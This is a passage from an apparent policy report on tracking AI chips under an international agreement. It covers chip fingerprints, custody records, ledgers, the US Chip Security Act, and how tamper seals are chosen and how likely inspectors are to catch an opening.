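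Warming the chips from 25 to 50 °C changed the frequency by 50,000 parts per million, more than the 5,000 to 30,000 by which the chips differed from one another. But two loops on the same chip warm up together, so the researchers used the ratio of their frequencies, which cut the temperature effect to 100 parts per million. Taking 10,000 as a typical difference between chips and 100 as the noise, they estimated that each measurement yields 3.3 bits, so ten loops could distinguish about 10 billion chips. They called the results preliminary, and their plots compare only a handful of chips.

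A delay PUF can also respond to many different challenges, because each input sends the signal along different paths. At enrolment, the inspectors would record a secret list of challenges and responses, then use each pair only once to prevent replays. Verayo, an MIT spin-off, sold tags based on this principle. According to the World Economic Forum's *Can computer chip ‘fingerprints’ help fight counterfeiting?* (2015), the tags used a different 128-bit number for each check, and Canon adopted them for cameras sold in China. An MIT News photograph shows one in the label on a camera box. Such a tag is hard to copy, but someone might still use a hair dryer, as in the Supermicro case, to move it to another box.

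Machine learning can predict the responses of some delay PUFs after training on a sample of their challenges and responses. Gassend and colleagues had already found that simply adding up the delays of the individual parts might predict the total delay of their most basic circuit closely enough to break it.

Designers have three main ways to protect a physical unclonable function (PUF). They can use circuits whose delays do not simply add up, which makes the PUF harder to model. They can use each challenge only once. They can also restrict access to the PUF, as *Controlled Physical Unknown Functions* (Gassend, Clarke and colleagues, 2002) proposes. In that design, outsiders can reach the PUF only through an algorithm physically bound to it, so the algorithm can limit which challenges it accepts and how much of the response it reveals.

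For chip custody, restricted access is probably the most important of these. Single-use challenges protect against someone who eavesdrops on the inspectors, but the host may own the chip for years and can send it challenges at any time. None of the three stops a replica from forwarding challenges to the real chip. Gassend and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for smart cards, where a card reader cannot confirm that it is communicating with the original card.

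### Reflective particle tags

Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed reflective particle tags to identify individual strategic weapons for arms control. Inspectors can apply these fingerprints to almost any object. Tolk (1992), in *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, says the designers wanted the tags to resist copying and transfer even after years in the hands of "a very determined adversary". An AI chip custody system would have to meet much the same requirement.

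To make a reflective particle tag, an inspector spreads clear resin containing tiny, shiny crystals of hematite, an iron ore, on the object and lets it harden. *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) gives the original mixture as 72 per cent hematite by weight. The crystals set at random angles, so when a reading device lights the tag from one side, only the facets at the right angle reflect light into the camera. Light from another side reflects off different facets. A forger would have to reproduce the position and tilt of many crystals, which a flat photograph could not do.

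Gonzales, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication*, tested software for comparing images of the tags. They compared one image of each of 244 tags with a database of 4,932 images, making about 1.2 million comparisons. On average, 45 per cent of the features matched when the tag and lighting were the same, and 0.02 per cent matched when either was different. The gap was much narrower at the extremes, because poor focus reduced one genuine match to 3.28 per cent, while the highest false match reached 0.46 per cent. A further check on the alignment of the images eliminated every false match.

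The software could not yet detect changes to a small area of a tag, so it could miss a piece that someone had cut out and replaced. Merkle and colleagues were still working on how to tell an accidental scratch from deliberate damage.

Merkle and colleagues' prototype reader was less dependable than the tags. It failed in 14 per cent of 1,543 trials, mostly because the software misread the printed label, but it verified the tag in every trial it completed. At that rate, about 570 of the 4,096 chips in the shipment would need a second reading. Merkle and colleagues expected a better barcode and custom software to reduce the failures.

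They also tested how well the tags stick to surfaces, including circuit boards. Samples made with a newer epoxy usually broke inside the tag before they came off the surface, so anyone pulling one off would probably destroy it. The exception was painted steel at −50 °C, where the paint gave way. Heat could be a problem for tags on AI hardware, because the original resin softens at around 50 °C and parts of a board near a 700-watt chip may get hotter than that. A tag on a server that will run again at the monitored facility would need a resin tested for those conditions.

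The standard reader is also awkward to use inside a crowded server, because it must lock onto a flat frame around the tag to accept only facets within about one degree of the right angle. *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) describes a handheld version that guides the operator into position and takes a rapid burst of images. In tests on two tags, 8 to 36 per cent of features matched for the same tag and almost none for a different one. But the handheld reader accepts light from a wider range of angles, so a forger could presumably be less precise. The paper describes the standard system as resistant to counterfeiting and undetected removal. Since Sandia designed the tags, the parties to an agreement would want their own specialists to try to defeat them.

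### Fingerprinting chips that already exist

An agreement would have to cover chips that are already in data centres, so it matters which of these methods inspectors can add afterwards.

| Fingerprint | Needs power | Can inspectors add it to a finished chip? | What a match identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory start-up pattern | Yes | Only if they can read the memory before anything overwrites it | The die |
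| Circuit delays | Yes | No, unless the die already has suitable circuits | The die |
| Reflective particle tag | No | Yes | The tag, and the part beneath it while the bond is intact |
| Image of a package or board | No | Yes | The surface in the image |

Photographing a surface adds nothing to the object, so a host might accept it more readily than a layer of resin. *SoK* (2024), a survey of anti-counterfeiting systems, describes the same approach for paper, whose microscopic surface texture can serve as a fingerprint. It also warns that the security of such systems has received little systematic study.

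In *COUNTERFOIL*, Dhanuskodi, Li and Holcomb (2020) use inexpensive cameras to enrol and verify features of the surface of a chip's package. They report that even a counterfeiter who stole a package's mould would have limited success in copying it. However, they were mainly concerned with recycled and relabelled parts, and a state could spend far more on a copy. The method would also need separate trials on the H100, whose package normally sits under a heat sink. An inspector would have to remove the heat sink and clean off the thermal paste without altering the surface before photographing it.

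The circuit board is easier to reach. Inspectors who photograph each board for the register could also take close-up images of a few chosen areas, including the solder joints around the package. This needs no power, so it would also work for the 41 or so dead modules in the hypothetical shipment. It could show that the same objects arrived, but not that those modules were genuine at enrolment.

A PUF in the die identifies the die but doesn't show the condition of the memory or board around it. Its response would be the same if some of the high-bandwidth memory had failed, or if a workshop had moved the package to another board and added a component there. *System-Level Counterfeit Detection Using On-Chip Ring Oscillator Array* (Wang, Han and Tehranipoor, 2019) similarly argues that existing counterfeit detection techniques cannot verify a complete system because they deal with either the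 chip or the circuit board. The inspectors would need to record the die's response and images of the board in the same register entry, and test the memory separately.

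## Keeping a record of every transfer

The inspectors in the hypothetical shipment now have a baseline of 4,096 chips, each with a recorded identity and a known server slot. Once the first crate moves, they also need a custody record, a log of where each chip is, who holds it and every transfer it has made. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues doesn't specify what this record should contain, but much of a workable design can come from the comparable records that drug distributors and electronics makers already keep.

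### Fields, events and signatures

Suppose a chip is in slot 5 of a server in crate 217 on truck 14. Seventeen hours into the journey, the chip's entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry for this chip |
|---|---|
| Identity | Public identity key, printed serial number, photographs of the board |
| Type and condition | H100 module, answered its challenge at registration |
| Container | Slot 5, server 217, crate 217, truck 14 |
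| Seal | Number of the seal on crate 217 |
| Holder | The carrier |
| Place | On the road, due at the monitored facility in 31 hours |
| Declared purpose | Storage |
| History | Registered, packed, sealed, handed over, each with a time and signatures |

Nobody should be able to edit the other fields directly. They should change only when someone records an event, which then stays in the history. If a clerk enters the wrong crate number, the correction is recorded as a new event and the mistake remains visible. Otherwise, a host could explain away a missing chip by editing an old entry.

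| Event | What changes | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Pack | The server's entry joins a crate | Host and inspector |
| Seal | The crate gains a seal number | Inspector, with the host as witness |
| Hand over | The carrier becomes the holder | Host and carrier |
| Receive | The monitored facility becomes the holder | Carrier and facility operator |
| Open | The crate's entry no longer vouches for its contents | Facility operator and inspector |
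| Repair | A new part joins the server, and the old part gets its own location | Technician and inspector |
| Destroy | The entry closes for good | Plant operator and the inspector who watched |

Each party should sign only for what it can see. A driver can count 16 crates and read 16 seal numbers but cannot see what is inside, so a driver's signature under a list of 128 chips is no evidence about the chips. A transfer record is also more reliable when the two signatories have different interests. An independent carrier will be held responsible for any later shortage, so it has good reason to refuse a wrong count. A carrier that belongs to the host has no such reason, so an inspector would need to sign the handover too.

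Repair is probably the easiest event to abuse. When a technician replaces a faulty module, the record needs to track both modules. If the technician overwrites the old module's identity with the new one's, the old module disappears from the record, and a host that reported 17 false repairs could assemble a covered cluster from the "broken" modules. The removed module should therefore keep its own entry, including its location, until someone certifies its destruction.

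### When a crate stands for eight chips

Logging each event separately for each chip would be slow. Packing, sealing, handing over, receiving and opening 4,096 chips would take 20,480 entries. The same journey would take only 1,600 if one entry could cover a crate with the server and chips inside it, or a truck with its 16 crates. Packing, sealing and opening would take 512 entries each, and handing over and receiving would take 32 each.

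The pharmaceutical industry calls the two steps of this method aggregation and inference. A manufacturer records which packages went into a case, and a wholesaler who receives the case intact scans its outer code and infers the serial numbers inside. The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 expressly permits this.

Inference carries errors forward, so if the packer put the wrong server in crate 217, every later signature repeats the mistake until someone opens the crate. For chips, the inference should therefore lapse as soon as anyone opens the crate for any reason, including a customs check or an accident, or finds the seal broken or its number wrong. The eight chips would then count as unconfirmed rather than missing until an inspector identifies them again.

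### How the drug record has performed

Under the 2013 Act, each package of most prescription medicines carries a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date in a machine-readable barcode. Companies that trade in the medicines must exchange this information electronically for each package and answer requests to verify a serial number.

Congress gave the drug industry ten years, until November 2023, to make the electronic exchange work. When that proved too short, the Food and Drug Administration allowed another year, then granted staggered exemptions that ran to May 2025 for manufacturers, August 2025 for wholesalers, November 2025 for larger pharmacies and November 2026 for small ones. Getting thousands of separate databases to exchange matching data was harder than printing serial numbers. The AI chip trade has far fewer manufacturers, which should help, but the draft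 agreement allows only 120 days for the first consolidation of chips.

Transfer records can also be forged, as a fraud that came to light in 2022 shows. The drug maker Gilead accused a network of distributors of selling pharmacies 85,247 counterfeit bottles of its HIV medicines, worth more than $250 million. Many were genuine Gilead bottles, bought back from patients and resold with forged papers that traced them to the company. Some contained a different drug.

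Package-level electronic records would have made the papers harder to forge. But a genuine bottle still has a genuine serial number when it is resold, and the US system doesn't require pharmacies to cancel that number when they dispense the medicine. Pharmacies in the European Union have had to cancel it since 2019, so a bottle resold there after dispensing should trigger an alert. Likewise, if the destruction plant doesn't close each AI chip's entry in the record, the host can reuse a shredded chip's identity for a chip it has kept, at least where inspectors rely on labels.

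### Traceability in the electronics trade

Two electronics standards cover parts of the record. SEMI, the trade association for chip-making equipment and materials, publishes T23, a specification for tracing single devices as they pass between companies. IPC-1782, from the electronics manufacturing association IPC, covers what goes into a product and sets four levels of detail. The customer and supplier choose among them according to risk. A whole batch of boards can share one list of materials at the lowest level, while the manufacturer can trace individual components to an individual board at the highest.

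Inspectors would want the highest level, because a record that tracks only batches cannot show that a particular network card left a particular server. Manufacturers of AI servers may well already hold much of this information for warranties and recalls, and an inspectorate could ask for it when setting up the register.

Both standards serve companies that want their own records to be right, such as a manufacturer tracing a faulty capacitor. The standards can supply field names and data formats for chip custody, but their use in factories is little evidence of how well they would work against a host that is trying to deceive whoever reads the records.

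### Marks against counterfeits

A record is useful only if the inspector can match it to the object. The US military has tried two ways of marking objects more securely than with a printed label.

In November 2012, the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for the US military, began requiring suppliers to mark microcircuits with ink containing plant DNA in a sequence specific to each supplier. The ink glows under an inspector's ultraviolet light, and a laboratory can read the DNA sequence from a swab. Suppliers objected to the cost and to depending on a single company for the ink. The agency later began marking the microcircuits itself at its test laboratory in Columbus, Ohio.

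A DNA ink mark shows who applied it but not whether the part was genuine at the time, so a distributor that marks a counterfeit by mistake makes it appear genuine. A sequence shared by all of a supplier's parts also doesn't distinguish individual chips. DNA ink could help authenticate an inspectorate's own labels, but the register would still need an identifier for each chip.

The second is SHIELD, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced in 2014. It aimed to build a "dielet", a speck of silicon about 0.1 millimetres square, that a manufacturer could put inside a chip's package or attach to an existing part. The dielet would have no electrical connection to the chip. An inspector would power it by holding a probe against the package. A remote server would then send the dielet a challenge, and the dielet would return an encrypted answer. Its sensors would also report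 signs of tampering.

This would suit chip custody well because it would work on a dead or unpowered module. DARPA's target price was less than one cent per dielet, or about $41 for the whole hypothetical shipment, although labour and probes would cost far more. These were design goals, and an inspectorate would need results from tests against a state-level opponent before relying on them. A dielet identifies the package it sits in, so a workshop that could move one intact could transfer that identity to another package. This is why DARPA wanted the dielet to be too fragile to survive removal.

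### What a shared ledger adds

The parties also have to decide who keeps the record. A host that keeps the record can rewrite it, but if the inspectorate keeps it, the host may fear that someone will alter an entry to frame the host.

A shared append-only ledger deals with both worries. Each new entry includes a cryptographic hash of the entry before it, and each party keeps its own copy of the ledger. Suppose that on Thursday the host changes Monday's entry for crate 217. The entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, and the other parties' copies still show the original. The host can still change its own copy, but it can't hide the change. The ledger is therefore tamper-evident, although people often call such systems tamper-proof.

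A signed log with a copy in each capital would be enough to record transfers, because the parties to an agreement know one another. They don't need a public blockchain like those cryptocurrencies use, where strangers compete to add entries. Getting everyone to join may be harder than the cryptography. The shipping company Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens, a shared blockchain record for container freight, in 2018 and announced its closure in 2022 because too few companies in the industry had committed to it.

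A ledger preserves what people enter, whether or not it is true. If an auditor in the Supermicro case had scanned the allegedly relabelled dummies into a ledger, the ledger would now hold a permanent, correctly signed and false record that the real servers were in the warehouse. A time stamp proves only that an entry existed by a certain time, not that the entry is true, so someone can write "sealed at 14:00" for a crate that is still open.

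Ledger entries have to be checked against evidence from outside the ledger. An inspector can send the chip a new challenge and attach its signed reply to the entry. The parties can also compare the sender's and receiver's accounts. Governments hold some independent data as well. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, propose searching customs records for imports of AI hardware that exceed the known needs of a region's declared facilities. Their precedent is Blue Lantern, a US State Department programme that checks arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. They acknowledge that a state could evade customs analysis by making chips at home or using older ones. Customs data would also miss an invented shipment that was recorded as domestic.

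### Secrecy and commitments by hash

A complete custody record would be worth stealing. Rivals would learn the size and location of a country's computing capacity, and perhaps the names of its customers. A thief would learn which truck carries $4 million worth of chips and when it leaves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a related objection to tracking through the chip itself. An attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might obtain the locations of chips in sensitive government and military systems.

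The host can keep most of the record private and still let inspectors check that the entries they choose haven't been changed. It does this by publishing a commitment to each entry. For crate 217, for example, the host writes the entry, adds a long random number, hashes the two together and gives the inspectors only the hash. If the inspectors later choose that crate, the host reveals the entry and the random number. The inspectors hash them again, and if the result matches the original hash, the host has not changed the entry since committing to it.

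The random number is essential because a serial number hashed on its own is easy to guess. A 13-digit serial number has 10 trillion possible values, and a computer that tries 10 billion hashes per second would test them all in about 17 minutes. Adding 128 random bits makes guessing infeasible.

A host can commit to the whole shipment with a single hash by building a Merkle tree. It hashes each of the 4,096 chip entries, joins the results in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 2,048 hashes. It repeats the pairing until one hash remains, after 12 rounds in total. To prove later that a particular chip was on the list, the host reveals that chip's entry and the 12 neighbouring hashes along the path to the top. At 32 bytes each, these hashes total 384 bytes and disclose nothing useful about the other 4,095 chips.

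Because of this secrecy, inspectors can check only what they open. If three of the 512 crates have false entries and the inspectors pick 51 at random, they have about a 27 per cent chance of picking at least one of the three. The random numbers also hide duplicates, because the same chip listed at two sites produces two unrelated hashes.

Splitting the record would solve the second problem. The host could leave chip identities open, so that duplicates are immediately visible, and commit by hash to locations, owners and routes. The inspectors already have the identities from registration, and an identity alone reveals little. While chips are in transit, the host could disclose their route only to the inspectors on board, and then to everyone else after arrival.

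### A registry for all AI chips

The record described so far covers one shipment, but some researchers want a permanent one that would follow every advanced chip from the factory onward. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes two connected systems as part of a plan to make a global pause in AI development enforceable.

Under a supply registry, chip makers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory logs, shipping documents and purchase data from large users, in regular and surprise audits. A chain-of-custody framework would then cover finished chips. Each chip would receive a cryptographic identifier at manufacture, and a central database would log its serial number, owners, location, declared use and transfers between organisations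 or across borders. Automated checks would flag anomalies, such as a chip that is registered to a laboratory in one region but sends activity reports from another.

A registry that starts at the factory could help inspectors find undeclared chips, as could a maker's full list of public keys. Inspectors could subtract the chips a country has declared from those the makers sold to it, then ask where the rest are. But the proposal registers each chip when it is made, so it leaves out chips already installed, and an agreement would have to deal with those first.

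The framework is still only an outline of a custody record. It lists the fields but doesn't specify who signs a transfer, how a container's entry relates to the chips inside or what happens after a repair. It also calls the database tamper-proof without explaining how a central operator would prove that it hadn't changed the records. Al Ramiah and colleagues recognise the problem of scale. Makers produce millions of such chips a year, so the system would have to be largely automatic, and they warn that it could become merely symbolic without routine, credible verification.

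### The US Chip Security Act

The legislation closest to a chip registry is a US anti-smuggling bill, the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with seven cosponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

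The bill would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion. A location signal, periodic on-site audits or attestations by a trusted company would all qualify. Under a secondary provision of the revised text that Huizenga offered in June (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), the Secretary of Commerce "may" keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end-user of each. The Secretary could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), required only holders of export licences to provide it.

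The duty to report has changed more. The 2025 draft told the Secretary to make licence holders report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was in the wrong hands or had been tampered with. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the committee passed, which requires a rule with a broader trigger. Companies would have to report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. That is much better for custody, because companies would have to report a chip that stops responding even without evidence of a crime. In Huizenga's June text, however, the rule only "may include" this duty.

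Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. It would help, but less than a custody record would. The bill covers a chip's current location and user but not its past transfers. The June text also excludes chips inside the United States, so in an agreement between the United States and China, China would learn nothing from the record about American data centres.

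The Act had not become law by early December 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, relayed a report that senators planned to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. On 3 December, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), from Marketplace, reported that Congress was still considering it along with several related bills. One advocate put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at as high as 65 per cent. If the Act fails before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. If it passes on the June timetable, the main requirement would take effect up to a year later.

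Industry has disputed whether the tracking is practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

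Nvidia has since announced some tracking on its own initiative. On 30 November, it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, for audits by the Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions in use. It presumably also needs the chips to be running, so it couldn't track a server that had been unplugged and crated for shipping. Until someone plugged the server in again, its entry in the record would depend on the signatures at each end and the seal on the crate.

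## Sealing crates, servers and rooms

The seal on crate 217 may cost as little as a dollar. Its usefulness depends mostly on how the inspector fits it and how carefully someone examines it at the destination.

### From fitting to examination

Sealing crate 217 would take five steps.

1. The inspector examines and photographs the empty crate, including its walls, hinges and the hasp that fastens the lid.
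2. The host's crew loads the registered server while the inspector watches, then closes the lid.
3. The inspector threads the seal's wire through the hasp, pulls it tight and closes the seal. Anyone who wants to lift the lid now has to cut the wire or open the seal.
4. The inspector enters the seal's number in the custody record and photographs the features that make this seal unique.
5. On arrival, an inspector examines the crate and the wire, then compares the seal with the photographs.

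The photographs matter because a state could copy a seal's printed number but would find a physical fingerprint much harder to reproduce.

A mistake in fitting a seal is hard to correct later because it is easy to miss. If the inspector leaves the wire loose enough for the lid to open a few centimetres, the seal will still look perfect on arrival.

Most seals don't send an alarm, so inspectors learn of an opening only when they return and check. In June 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the first goal of any visit to Iran would be to check whether the agency's seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing (Kelly, 2026, *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*).

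### The IAEA's seals

The IAEA has used its metal cup seal since the 1960s. *Safeguards* (2022), an issue of the IAEA Bulletin, describes a copper and brass device no larger than a coin. A wire runs around the item and into the seal, and the inspector snaps a double copper cap onto the base to hold the wire. The cap and base have unique markings on their inner surfaces. To check the seal, an inspector cuts the wire and takes all the parts to the agency's headquarters in Vienna, so each seal works only once.

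Heidi Smartt of Sandia, who also worked on the handheld reader for reflective particle tags, told Nuclear Engineering International that staff mark the inside of each seal with scratches and solder, then photograph it before use. When the seal comes back, they open it, compare it with the photograph and look for signs of tampering. She called this examination relatively subjective, because staff have to handle the seal and judge whether anything about it worries them.

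The material costs about a dollar, but examining the seals occupies about two staff. If each works 1,700 hours a year and together they examine 17,000 seals, each seal takes about 12 minutes. At that rate, examining the seals from the 512 crates in the invented shipment would take 102 hours at a distant laboratory. The monitored facility might unpack the servers and switch them on before the results came back.

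A fibre-optic seal replaces the wire with a bundle of light-carrying fibres. In the Cobra seal, which the IAEA also uses, closing the body cuts some of the fibres at random. When the inspector shines a light into the loop, the uncut fibres produce a pattern of bright dots, which a camera records. Opening the seal or cutting the loop changes the pattern. An inspector can read a Cobra on site and leave it in place, but each one costs about $100.

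Electronic seals cost up to a few thousand dollars. They also use a fibre-optic loop, but they send light through it continuously and log the time whenever it opens or closes, which no passive seal can do. If a truck arrives with an opened seal, the log could show whether the doors were open for ten minutes at a customs post or for six hours somewhere else.

The agency is replacing its older electronic seal with one called the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the new seal was in use at eight facilities in four states, and that designers finished a wireless version in 2024. The availability of the agency's electronic seals, cameras and other installed systems exceeded 99.9 per cent in the year to June 2025. If electronic seals failed at a rate of 0.1 per cent per use, shipments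 with 512 seals each would average about one failure in every two shipments. The real rate could be higher, because the agency's figure comes mainly from equipment in fixed installations, which isn't shaken as it would be in a truck.

The newest passive model, the field-verifiable passive seal, is made of aluminium and polycarbonate and has a unique pattern etched into its surfaces. It needs no tools, battery or maintenance. An inspector takes three reference photographs of the seal with a dedicated reader, which also records the seal's location. On a later visit, an inspector photographs the seal again and compares the new images with the earlier ones, which the reader's software provides. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of the agency's annual report for 2022, the reader also shows who attached the seal and when.

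Development took 12 months and included destructive tests and the assessment of thousands of variations. The agency began using the seal in 2022 and was still phasing out the metal cup in mid-2025. This is probably the most useful of the four types for crates of chips, because inspectors can read it at the loading dock before anyone opens the crate.

### How many seals inspectors can handle

Chip inspectors would need to read far more seals in one place than nuclear inspectors usually do. The IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to an agency video reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The IAEA's fact sheet for 2023 gives a figure of 26,000, which includes seals on nuclear material, critical equipment in facilities and the agency's own safeguards equipment, such as cameras.

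Published figures for 2021 appear to conflict. The IAEA's fact sheet gives 27,900 seals, while an article in the agency's bulletin gives "over 17 000 passive seals". The larger figure probably also counts electronic seals. Nuclear Engineering International repeats the 17,000 figure without the word "passive", which makes it look like a total.

The IAEA verified about two seals for each of the roughly 14,600 days its inspectors spent in the field in 2021, alongside much other work. The hypothetical shipment would bring 512 sealed crates to one dock at once, about 2 per cent of the agency's seal count for all of 2025. If an agreement required moving a million chips in the same kind of crate, 125,000 crate seals would be needed, about five times the agency's annual count. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days for consolidation, so a seal that has to go back to a laboratory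 looks impractical.

### Enclosures that sense a breach anywhere

Inspectors can check a container's walls by eye only if the surface is simple and they have time. The alternative is to make the whole surface sensitive to damage.

Makers of payment terminals and other security hardware already wrap circuits in a fine conductive mesh. If a drill cuts a line in the mesh or connects two of them, a monitoring circuit erases the secret keys inside. The monitoring circuit usually needs a battery, which is inconvenient for a device that spends months in a warehouse.

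*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes a cover that needs no battery because it uses its mesh as a physically unclonable function. The cover is a flexible circuit board with a fine mesh of electrodes. When the device starts, a circuit under the cover checks for broken or joined lines, then measures the capacitance between electrodes, which varies slightly from one cover to the next. The device derives a key from these measurements and uses it to decrypt its data. Damaging the cover while the power is off should change the measurements, so the device would fail to recover the key at the next start.

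They made 115 covers, compared their electrical properties and tested the design against physical attacks and environmental conditions. This is good evidence that an ordinary circuit-board factory can make such covers with enough variation between them, but much weaker evidence about AI servers, because the covers protect a small circuit board. A crate of 1.2 by 0.8 by 0.7 metres has about 4.7 square metres of surface, so 512 crates would need about 2,400 square metres of mesh. Covering single modules would take less material, but a cover that stayed on at the monitored facility would have to let out 700 watts of heat.

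Radio can protect a much larger space with very little hardware. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues placed antennas inside a server's metal case. Radio waves travelling between the antennas reflect off every surface, so the received signal depends on how everything in the case is arranged. The system records a reference signal and raises an alarm if a later measurement differs from it by more than a set threshold.

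To test it, they drilled holes in the case of a standard server and pushed in thin metal needles, varying the thickness, position and depth. The server was running during the test, and its fans disturbed the signal. The system reliably detected a needle 0.3 millimetres thick once it was a centimetre inside. It also detected a 0.1-millimetre needle, about the width of a hair, but not in every position. Removing a module would disturb the signal far more than inserting a needle, so sensitivity is unlikely to be the main problem for chip custody.

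False alarms are a greater worry. A truck jolts the servers for two days, and a cable that shifts by a few millimetres also changes the reflections. If each of the 512 crates takes one measurement a minute for 48 hours, the shipment produces about 1.5 million measurements. A false-alarm rate of one in a million would give one or two false alarms. A rate of one in 100,000 would give about 15, and inspectors would have to identify the chips in each of those crates again. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the system would also miss more intrusions. Before anyone relied on radio sensing in transit, somebody would have to drive crates around for several days and count the alarms.

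Sandia has built a visual alternative, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as a prototype. The engineers fill small seals with water beads soaked in L-DOPA, a chemical that turns dark brown when it meets oxygen. Any damage lets in air and permanently darkens the beads. The beads come in several colours, and their random arrangement identifies the seal. The team has also made whole enclosures from acrylic tubes, and the stain on these can show where someone broke in.

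The stain can appear within an hour and becomes very easy to see within 24 hours. That is fast enough for nuclear stores, where inspectors may not return for months. On a 48-hour journey, a breach shortly before arrival might leave only a faint mark, so inspectors would have to look again the next day. The materials are cheap, but assembly requires an oxygen-free atmosphere, and Sandia has not worked out the cost of production.

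### Choosing what to seal

Inspectors could seal each module, server, crate or truck, or the room where the crates are stored. The table is based on one seal per item and two minutes to read each seal. It also shows how many seals a host would have to open to take 17 chips, one more than the draft agreement's 16-chip threshold.

| Item sealed | Seals | Reading time | Seals opened to take 17 chips |
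|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 4,096 | 137 hours | 17 |
| Server | 512 | 17 hours | 3 |
| Crate | 512 | 17 hours | 3 |
| Truck | 32 | About an hour | 1 |
| Room | 1 | 2 minutes | 1 |

Module seals would show whether someone had removed a chip from its board, but inspectors would have to open every server to read them. This would take 128 hours at the 15 minutes per server assumed for registration.

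Sealing the servers avoids this, but many servers have drives, fans and power supplies that slide out with the lid closed, so a seal on the lid wouldn't protect them. The power sockets are also on the outside, so someone could run the server without disturbing the seal.

For a short journey, the crate is probably the best item to seal. It covers the sockets and the removable parts, and it has flat walls that an inspector can examine quickly, whereas a server's casing is full of ventilation holes.

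Truck seals are cheap, but officials may have legitimate reasons to open a truck. If customs officers break the only seal, the inspectors lose continuity of knowledge over all 128 chips. If the crates inside are also sealed, the inspectors can read the 16 crate seals in about half an hour and carry on. Otherwise, they would have to open 16 servers and identify the chips again, which would take about four hours at the rate used for registration and might require power at the roadside.

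A room seal suits storage, where nobody needs to enter for months, but it becomes a nuisance if technicians need access every week. For such stores, the IAEA has a laser curtain that detects intrusion into a defined area, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask. The agency had installed it at five facilities in four states by the end of 2024. A chip store could combine a similar system with cameras.

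For the journey, a reasonable plan would use an electronic seal on each truck and a field-verifiable passive seal on each crate. One inspector would need about 18 hours to read all 544 seals, and six would need about three hours. At $3,000 each, the electronic seals would cost $96,000. Using electronic seals on the crates as well would add about $1.5 million. This is only about 1.2 per cent of the value of the chips, and the seals are reusable, but the crate seals' logs would add little if the truck seals had already recorded the same times.

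### The chance of noticing an opening

No examination catches every opened seal. Suppose the inspectors notice each opening with probability p, independently of the others, and the host has to open k seals. The inspectors miss all k openings with probability (1 − p)^k, so they notice at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance of noticing one opening | One truck seal | Three crate seals | 16 crate seals |
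|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 81% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 99.998% |

The last column corresponds to the theft of a whole truckload. Even a mediocre examination would probably reveal it if each crate had its own seal. A host that tried to avoid notice by taking one module from every server would have to open all 512 crates, and inspectors who detected only 1 per cent of openings would still have a 99.4 per cent chance of catching it.

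The calculation assumes that inspectors read every seal. If they read a random half to save time, the chance of noticing an opening falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the chance of detecting at least one of three openings falls from 87.5 to about 58 per cent. Reading all the crate seals takes 17 hours, so sampling saves too little time to be worth it.

Inspectors will also suspect some seals that nobody has touched. If they wrongly doubt 1 per cent of intact seals, they will suspect about five crates in an honest shipment and have to identify about 40 chips again.

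### When one weakness affects every seal

The assumption of independence is the weak part of this calculation. Seals of one type share a design, and inspectors examine them in the same way, so a host that has learned to open one without leaving a visible trace can probably open them all.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the host has such a method. If it does, the inspectors notice nothing, however many seals it opens. The overall chance of detection is then 0.9 × (1 − (1 − p)^k). With p at 50 per cent, it is about 79 per cent for three seals and 90 per cent for 16 or 512. Adding more seals of the same type can't raise it above 90 per cent.

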